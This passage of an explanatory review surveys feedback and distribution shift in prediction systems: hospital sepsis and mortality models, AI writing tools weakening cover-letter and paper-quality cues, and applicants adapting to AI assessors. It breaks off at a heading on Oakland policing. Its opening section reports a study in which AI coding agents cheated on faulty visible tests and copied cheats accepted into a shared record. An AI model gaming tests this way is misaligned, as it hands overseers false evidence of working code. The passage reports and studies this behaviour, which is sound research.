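In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. This accurate description of the system was apparently enough to make many agents treat passing the tests as the real goal.

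A cheat in the record shows an agent a method that works and also suggests that the team tolerates it. To separate these two influences, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and 68% still copied it when the label included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

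Copying accepted work is usually a sensible rule. A programmer who joins a project learns its customs from code that has passed the tests, and when the tests are sound, acceptance is a valid cue to good work. In Vaid's teams, the faulty test made the cue misleading, and each agent that followed it added another accepted cheat to the record for the next agent to see. This endogenous shift happens within a single task, without any change to the models' weights.

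The habit carried over to new problems much more within a conversation than through notes. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

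Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker than the others, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. But in separate teams with an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated, so the spread is hard to explain without copying. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

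Warnings helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied about 80% of the agents. Accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models, though less in some. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Susceptibility depends on how developers train a model, but the ranking of models may change with the task. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

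In ordinary use, teams of agents share code and records, and some automated tests contain mistakes. The experiments were less typical because every problem had a faulty test that no honest program could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% therefore estimates how often agents copy a cheat once it has appeared and the system has accepted it. The total amount of cheating also depends on how often cheats appear and are accepted in working teams, which is still unknown.

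## Hospital prediction models before and after deployment

Hospitals keep detailed patient records before and after adopting a prediction model, so researchers can track the model's performance from testing into use. A model may do worse in use because the hospital or the year differs from those in its training data, which is an exogenous shift. It may also appear to do worse because doctors heeded its warnings and prevented what it had predicted, which is an endogenous shift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes both problems and argues that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated.

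### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often recognize it late. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported an AUC of 0.63.

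Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study. Patients for whom the model raised an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis later in their stay, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

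Epic and the Michigan team measured accuracy differently, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures does not reflect distribution shift alone. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a highly valid cue to sepsis, but the doctor who has just written it learns nothing new from it.

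Later tests of the first version gave similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. But results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Epic changed the algorithm and several other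 things besides adding local retraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

False alarms remained common. When the alert cutoff was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That cutoff ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals on the model's 0-to-100 scale, so a hospital that used another's cutoff could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

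The second version may still depend partly on what doctors already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals not to assume that a model will perform equally well before signs of that suspicion appear. Wong and colleagues found that the AUC fell by only one to three points when they counted just scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

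*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis. The restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, because the model's precision rose while it ranked patients less accurately. The model's usefulness before doctors suspect sepsis therefore seems to vary between hospitals.

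### Changes over the years

A model's discrimination, or how well it ranks patients by risk, can hold up while its calibration, or how accurate its probabilities are, gets worse. For example, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, then run on replayed data from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC, which measures discrimination, was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But the average daily error in the predicted number of beds needed grew from 0.04 to 7.42. Performance fell mostly between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

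If every patient's chance of admission falls by a fifth, for example, the patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUC barely changes. But a model that still predicts the old risks will lead the hospital to prepare 100 beds when it needs 80.

Retraining every six months raised the average AUC in the replay to 0.893, but forecasts in a replay cannot affect patients. When forecasts can affect patients, the new records also contain the effects of the old model, and retraining on them may do harm.

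### How successful treatment corrupts the labels

A model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes it has to predict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die under ordinary care, and a model flags 90 of them along with 400 patients who would survive. Doctors then treat the flagged patients more intensively and save 30 of the 90. The table shows what the hospital would record in each case.

| Patients | Ordinary care | Doctors act on the warnings |
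|---|---|---|
| Flagged, died | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged, survived | 400 | 430 |
| Not flagged, died | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, survived | 500 | 500 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, seems to fall from 90% to 86%. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, seems to fall from 56% to 54%. The share of flagged patients who die falls from 18% to 12%. The model flagged the same patients in both cases, but the figures fall because each flagged patient who is saved now counts as a false alarm.

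The distortion can be much larger than this. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant while doctors increasingly acted on its alerts. Once the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

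Treatment can also make a cue that doctors have used for decades look uninformative. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tried to predict deaths within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London from one feature at a time. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, did no better than chance, while age did much better. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, and doctors can treat severe bleeding but not age. Ellis and colleagues conclude that a model trained on such records may learn to find patients who will die regardless of treatment, rather than those doctors could save. Their data are consistent with treatment having hidden haemoglobin's predictive value but don't prove it, because haemoglobin might predict deaths within a day poorly even without treatment.

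Retraining builds the distortion into the next model. In the invented case, 30 patients looked like others who died, but were recorded as surviving. Unless the new model is also trained on data showing who got extra treatment, it will underestimate the danger of their symptoms. Its forecasts may be correct when doctors respond as they would to a strong warning. But if its milder warnings lead doctors to respond less, some future patients like these will die.

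### A simulation of 130,000 admissions

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated how much damage this could do. (Akhil Vaid, who led the work, is not the Vaid who studied cheating among AI agents.) They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The patients were real, but the researchers invented the effects of the models. They published the final version in 2023, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* summarizes its results for three situations:

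- A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when doctors had already been using a model that predicts kidney injury.
- Two models in use at the same time cut each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

For the first situation, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, used it to flag patients in the next, and changed a fixed share of the deaths it had correctly predicted to survivals. Then they retrained the model and repeated this. The share ranged from 5% to 75%. Even 5% assumes that the warnings prevent some deaths. For example, doctors might act on one correct warning in five and prevent a death in a quarter of those cases.

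After each retraining, the researchers reset the cutoff so that the model still caught 90% of deaths, so any loss of discrimination appeared as lower specificity. At the 5% setting, specificity after one retraining was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 730 false alarms instead of 560 for every 1,000 patients who would survive. The AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Performance roughly levelled off after another round or two.

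Another assumption may partly explain why so few changed labels did so much damage. The researchers assumed that doctors would neglect some patients the model had classed as safe, and changed 1% of those patients' records from survival to death. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, then at the 5% setting the model's warnings save four or five people, but neglect kills about four of the 396 survivors it had correctly left unflagged. These added deaths are among patients who look healthy, so the model has to flag many more healthy-looking patients to keep catching 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

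In the second situation, one illness can lead to another or to death. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries, for example, also prevents some of the deaths that follow them. In the New York training data, 404 of 1,074 deaths came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When the kidney model's successes changed 18 of these records, the specificity of a new model for predicting death fell from 0.63 to 0.58. With 185 changed records, it fell to 0.54. The team that builds the death model may not know that the kidney model affected its data.

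The loss in the third situation follows largely from how the researchers defined an invalid forecast. Whenever doctors acted on one model's warning, the researchers counted the other model's forecast for that patient as invalid, reasoning that treatment had changed the patient's condition. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, more than half of the forecasts became invalid. But treating a patient's kidneys does not necessarily make a forecast of death wrong, and a hospital can run the other model again on fresh measurements.

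The simulation shows that retraining can fail under plausible conditions, but its percentages depend on how often doctors act, how many patients they neglect and how well treatment works. Vaid and colleagues chose these rates instead of measuring them, and assumed that developers retrain without accounting for treatment. Giving the models data on which patients doctors had treated because of a warning, or removing those patients from the data, restored only part of their lost performance.

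### Harmful forecasts that come true

Successful treatment makes a good model look bad, but a model can also harm patients and still discriminate well after deployment, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those who a model predicts will survive for six months. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

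Suppose a hospital has been treating 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70% survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 70% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. Doctors see the poor forecast for the second group and stop treating those patients, and their survival rate falls to 20%.

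Twenty more patients die, but the forecast of poor survival looks right. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups now differ more. The only warning sign is in the calibration, since the model predicted 40% survival and 20% survived. Retraining removes that sign. The new model predicts 20% survival, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. Retraining again would produce the same prediction, and the hospital no longer treats anyone in this group whose survival could reveal the mistake.

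*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital reserves a machine that adds oxygen to the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. If the machine later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will not show it.

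The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cutoff. Only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in the AUC means the groups' outcomes have moved further apart. Whether that is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
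|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the first row. The last row includes ordinary successful deployments, in which a hospital starts to treat high-risk patients, the treatment works, and the model's AUC falls. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the researchers left more complicated cases for later work.

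Under their second theorem, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each group, doctors treat patients as they did before or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model would stay calibrated only if 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survived without treatment, which would mean the treatment had never affected their survival.

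Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because their theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If a treatment doesn't prolong life, a model that leads doctors to stop giving it will stay calibrated for survival and spare patients the side effects. With more than two groups of patients, gains and losses could also cancel out. For example, a model might predict 50% survival for two groups of 100 patients each and lead doctors to save ten more people in one group and ten fewer in the other, which would leave average survival at 50%. But the theorem does refute the common assumption that a model doctors rely on should ideally stay calibrated.

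### Evidence from models in use

After the four health systems switched to the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts did not distort the labels much. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the study has no comparison with a period without alerts.

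That study's definition of sepsis also makes the result hard to interpret. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted these steps could therefore add a case to the records and make the model look more accurate. But early treatment could also remove a case by preventing organ damage. The recorded rate of sepsis would stay the same if these effects balanced.

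At Mass General Brigham, the same version ran for almost six months without doctors seeing its scores, so it could not have influenced them. Its AUC was 0.89, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 found under the same general definition of sepsis in the four systems where doctors did see alerts. This is evidence against a very large feedback effect, but it is weak because the hospitals differed in many other ways. Dutta and colleagues also found no decline in accuracy over their study period, though one would not expect a decline in such a short time.

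*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies, only three of which measured the real clinical effects of alerts. One, a Thai trial, randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a model's alerts. With alerts, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two larger effects. In one study, deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose care teams confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours than among those whose teams did not. But teams may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to more obvious infections, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. The other study compared deaths before and after a hospital adopted a different sepsis model and estimated a 17% reduction, after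 adjusting for season, patient mix and existing trends.

The largest reduction comes from a randomized trial of an early warning system called CONCERN. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports preliminary findings of 35.6% fewer deaths. If a model that predicts death had the same effect, a group with a correctly forecast risk of 10% would have a death rate of 6.4%, and the model would seem to overstate the risk by more than half. At least 35.6% of the model's correct warnings would have prevented a death, far above the lowest setting in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues.

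Alerts can also change what doctors do without helping patients. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials of alerts for acute kidney injury in which doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better overall. In one trial, 15.6% of patients at non-teaching hospitals died with alerts, compared with 8.6% without them. Both trials alerted doctors to injuries patients already had, so they didn't test the effect of predicting an injury.

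Large effects on patients therefore occur, but too few studies exist to say how often. These effects also don't directly show how much a model's labels have changed. A sepsis patient whom doctors save still counts as a sepsis case, so a sepsis model can prevent many deaths without corrupting its own labels. Preventing those deaths would instead corrupt the labels of a model that predicts death, as in the second situation Vaid and colleagues simulated.

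A direct test of their retraining result would compare a model retrained on patients whose doctors saw its warnings with one retrained on similar patients whose doctors did not. Many hospitals lack the records for this comparison. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that hospital data may not show whether a doctor used a model for a particular patient. Even when the data do, they don't show whether the doctor followed the recommendation, changed it or chose a treatment that the patient never received.

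## Job applications and scientific papers after AI writing tools

AI can change the cues people use to make judgments, as well as the outcomes they try to predict. A feature that used to take skill or effort may become easy for anyone to produce. For example, employers have long treated a cover letter tailored to the job as a sign of a good applicant, but language models now let any applicant generate one in seconds. This shift is endogenous because AI use causes it. However, most of the judges studied so far are people rather than AI systems.

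### Why a costly letter is informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how something of no use in itself can reveal ability. His theory, costly signalling, requires that the signal be easier for able people to produce than for others.

Suppose an applicant gains $12 if an employer thinks they are an able worker. Each point of tailoring in a letter costs an able applicant $1 of time and a weaker one $3. A letter with 4 points would cost the able applicant only $4 but the weaker one the whole $12, leaving no gain from faking it. Employers can therefore trust letters with more than 4 points.

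A writing tool then cuts the cost of a point to $0.50 for able applicants and $0.80 for weaker ones. Weaker applicants gain by imitating any letter with fewer than 15 points, so an able applicant needs 15 points to stand out. That costs $7.50, so cheaper writing has left the able applicant worse off. The cost of standing out is $12 times the able applicant's cost per point divided by the weaker applicant's, and it rises as the tool makes writing almost as easy for weaker applicants as for able ones. A letter can also match a job advertisement only so closely, and if no letter can score more than 10 points, able applicants can't stand out at all.

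In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) gets a similar result from a model in which AI companies choose their tools' features and prices. A company can profit by improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then buy more help to stay ahead. Employers can ask for evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial.

### A letter-writing tool on Freelancer.com

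Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April 2023, without advance notice, the company launched a tool that writes a cover letter for a given job with one click. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use it, and employers could not see which workers had used it.

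Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids from the three months before the launch and the five months after it. They scored each letter's tailoring from 0 to 1 by how closely its distinctive words matched those of the job description. After the launch, workers used the tool for about 17% of letters and sent more than three quarters of these within a minute of clicking the button.

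The researchers first compared workers with and without access to the tool. Access raised tailoring by 19%, with the largest gains among workers whose earlier letters had been generic. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by about 5%. The callback result is fragile because it assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

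They then compared how all employers responded to letters before and after the launch. Among letters by the same worker, an extra 0.1 of tailoring was associated with a 0.37-point higher chance of a callback before the launch and a 0.18-point higher chance afterwards, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the site, grew by 22%.

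These are before-and-after changes with no unaffected group of employers for comparison, so the tool may not account for all of them. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and workers could also use it to write letters.

Employers also gave less weight than before to tailoring in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for those letters and by 70% for letters written with the tool, which suggests that employers recognized some of the AI letters. Some of the "unassisted" letters may have come from ChatGPT, however.

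The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before the launch and by 28.5% among the rest. It fell within the first month in both groups. Few employers on the site hire repeatedly, so they are very unlikely to have learned from a series of disappointing workers. They more likely noticed the sudden supply of polished letters or had heard about ChatGPT. The assessor in the earlier college certificate example had to wait months for results, but these employers reacted to a change in how people produced the cue, which they could see much sooner.

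### Whether tailored letters still predicted good work

Callbacks measure how much weight employers gave to tailoring, so the 52% fall is a change in cue use. Whether employers were right to give tailoring less weight depends on its cue validity, and testing that requires data on how well the hired workers did the job.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, did this with data from the same site. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and mid-2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each engaged with the particular job. Before the release of ChatGPT, each extra point on that scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the spring and summer of 2024, the estimate was zero, with a margin of error small enough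 to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

Galdin and Silbert measured workers' effort by the time between their first look at a job and their application. Workers who took longer were more likely to earn five stars, and this link was almost as strong in 2024 as before ChatGPT. In that earlier period, the same worker also wrote a more tailored letter when they took longer, so employers could use the letter to judge effort they couldn't observe. But when workers used the site's own AI tool, letters that took longer were less tailored.

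Employers may still have learned something from workers' editing that the tailoring scores didn't measure. Cui and colleagues found that the same worker won jobs more often with AI drafts they had spent longer editing. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. But workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

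The five-star results cover only workers who got the job. This can make tailoring look less useful than it is, because an employer who hires someone despite a generic letter has probably seen some other strength. But this bias should be largest when employers rely heavily on letters, as they did before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to explain why the link disappeared later.

Employers kept using the cue after it lost its validity. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut. In 2024 it still helped as much as a $15 cut. Perhaps employers learned something useful from letters that ratings don't capture, such as whether a worker was easy to deal with. If not, they were still relying on a cue that no longer predicted good work.

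Galdin and Silbert's timeline also suggests that general-purpose tools were partly responsible for weakening the link between letter quality and hiring. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored three points higher was associated with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and fell to about 10% after the site launched its own tool.

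### How steady totals can hide a change in who gets work

Cui and colleagues found no clear change in bids, wages, or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, though one might expect a market that had lost a useful cue to fill fewer jobs or pay different wages.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in which able workers find it easier to write good cover letters, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the market without the information in letters, leaving employers to choose by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation and country. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, but the share of jobs filled fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%.

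The table shows how the chance of being hired changed for four groups of workers. Here, "cost" means the time and effort a worker needs to do the job.

| Workers | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they need to show employers that they are worth a higher price. Without cover letters they can't, and cheaper workers win more of the jobs.

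The steady totals are compatible with the simulated harm, because a hiring rate counts only how many jobs employers fill. It stays the same if a less able worker takes a job that an abler one would have had. Employers in the simulation even gained slightly, because they paid less for the weaker workers.

The simulation predicted a 5% fall in the average winning bid, but Cui and colleagues did not observe one. The simulation removed letters entirely, while real employers still gave them some weight and paid more attention to reputation. Five months may also be too short for prices to adjust. Nobody has observed changes as large as 19% and 14% in the real market. Those figures estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, and they depend on a measure of ability that Galdin and Silbert inferred from workers' effort and bids.

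Reputation was a sensible cue because it is hard to fake and predicted five-star work both before and after ChatGPT. But in Galdin and Silbert's model, all the visible characteristics together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so they could not replace the information the letters had provided. Relying on reputation also disadvantages newcomers. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of the applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse in college admissions or among people seeking a first job, where there may be no work history to check.

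### Experiments in which AI help hurts or improves screening

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, recruited 343 people whose work experience they knew, so they did not have to infer ability as researchers studying a real market do. Each person wrote pitches for a job or a business idea in a field they had worked in and in one they had not, so about half of the pitches came from experts. They wrote first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. These evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

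The researchers report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The evidence that evaluators became less sure is stronger than the evidence that they became less accurate. Their uncertainty rose by about 4%, and their squared errors rose by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. But the plain average of the squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that chance could explain. With ChatGPT, evaluators made fewer confident judgments, both right (19% of all judgments, down from 22%) and wrong (16%, down from 17%).

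Even when writers had not used ChatGPT, evaluators did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which would have given an average squared error of 0.25. Evaluators seem to have sensed that ChatGPT had made the writing less informative, because they were willing to pay about $39 for a further check on a writer who had used it, compared with $37 for one who had not.

In Cowgill and colleagues' theory, the effect of AI depends mostly on whom it helps more. Suppose experts' pitches score 6 on average and other people's score 4. If ChatGPT adds 1 point to the experts' pitches and 2.5 to the others, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, and evaluators find it harder to tell the groups apart. If it adds 3 points to the experts' pitches and 1 to the others, the gap doubles to 4.

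The experiment found some evidence of both patterns. Over the whole sample, ChatGPT seemed to help non-experts slightly more than experts. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately when the writers used ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that experts knew their field's English terms and could use them to steer ChatGPT, even if their general English was weak. An AI tool can therefore make a cue more valid if the cue previously reflected something irrelevant, such as fluency in a second language.

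*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that have little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers came to give less weight to tailoring, even in letters written without the site's AI writing tool. This would make sense if employers often couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, and so couldn't reward applicants who wrote their own.

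### Complex prose in scientific papers

Readers of scientific papers also take good writing as a sign of good work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this cue is, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large repositories. They measured the prose's complexity by sentence and word length. For papers posted since 2023, they also checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024.

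To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for the same differences in newer abstracts. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers that seemed to be human-written, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three repositories and with several other measures of style.

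Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. This may be right, but publication is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on the decisions of editors and reviewers, much as a callback depends on an employer's. If reviewers recognized AI prose and marked papers down for it, complex prose would be associated with rejection even where the research was sound. That would be a change in how reviewers use the cue rather than in its validity. The researchers found the same reversal in review scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, but those scores are reviewers' judgments too. A measure that didn't depend on how a paper reads, such as whether its results could be reproduced, would be better evidence of validity.

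The detection method examines only abstracts and probably misses authors who edited the AI's text heavily. Among the papers it flags, complex prose may partly reflect how much of the text the AI wrote. The study can't establish cause, because scientists chose whether to use AI, and those with weaker results may have relied on it more. Papers posted in the spring of 2024 had only a few months to reach publication, although the reversal remained when the researchers adjusted for month of posting and field.

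Reviewers now have more papers to judge and a less dependable cue to their quality. Researchers who adopted AI posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who did not, depending on the repository. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, as employers on Freelancer.com relied more on work histories. This could cancel AI's benefit to researchers who write in English as a second language. Output increased most among researchers with Asian names, many of whom are probably in that group.

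### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

People may also change how they present themselves because they think an AI will judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants (*AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2025). In one study, people imagined applying to a college and said how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical (6.00 out of 7, compared with 5.59 among those who expected a human) and less intuitive.

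Another study included people who described themselves without being assessed. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more for an AI.

Most of the studies used self-ratings in imagined situations. In a more realistic one, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes to get into a real pool of research participants, and those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the four analytical attributes higher. The effects were usually small. Goergen and colleagues imagine an employer who accepts only people who score above 6, and calculate that 27% of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them. That figure probably overstates the AI's effect, because some people would cross any cutoff by answering a little differently on another day.

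The effect seems to come from a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. When the researchers asked people to write about why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. Participants had no information about what the assessor rewarded. A question about analytical thinking could therefore become a worse cue once a firm announced that an AI would read the answers, even if the AI ignored that question.

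Here the data depend on what people believe about the model, not on the model's parameters as in the basic theory of performative prediction. A firm that changed the model without changing that belief would keep getting the same distorted answers.

### Whether an AI screener would adjust

Employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored letters within a month. None of these studies tests whether an AI screener would do the same. A model with fixed weights and instructions would keep scoring the same letter the same way even after letters became easier to write.

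In Galdin and Silbert's study, the language model gave letters written with the site's tool an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. The study needed a fixed standard, but a screening program that ranked applicants by that score would have put many AI-written letters at the top just when employers were learning to discount them. Some AI judges also prefer AI writing, which could make the problem worse.

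A developer could retrain the screener on employers' recent callbacks, which would teach it how employers now use cues, including any mistakes they make. Ratings of finished jobs would be a better guide to the cues' validity, but they arrive later and exist only for people who got the work. If the screener is a language model, the developer could also state in its instructions that applicants now have a writing tool.

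Freelancer.com's records would allow a direct test of these options. Researchers could give an AI screener applications from before and after April 2023 and compare, for each period, how much tailoring raised its ratings with how well tailoring predicted five-star work. Running the test with and without a warning about the tool would show whether the screener can use that information as quickly as the employers did.

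## Feedback in policing data and in markets

Employers learned less from tailored cover letters once any worker could generate one. But acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. When police patrol the places where software predicts crime, they find crimes they would otherwise have missed, and the new records make the prediction look right. Stock markets also shift endogenously, but usually with the opposite effect. Traders who buy a share because software predicts a rise push the price up at once, which leaves less of a rise for the next trader and erodes the software's advantage.

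### Drug crime in Oakland

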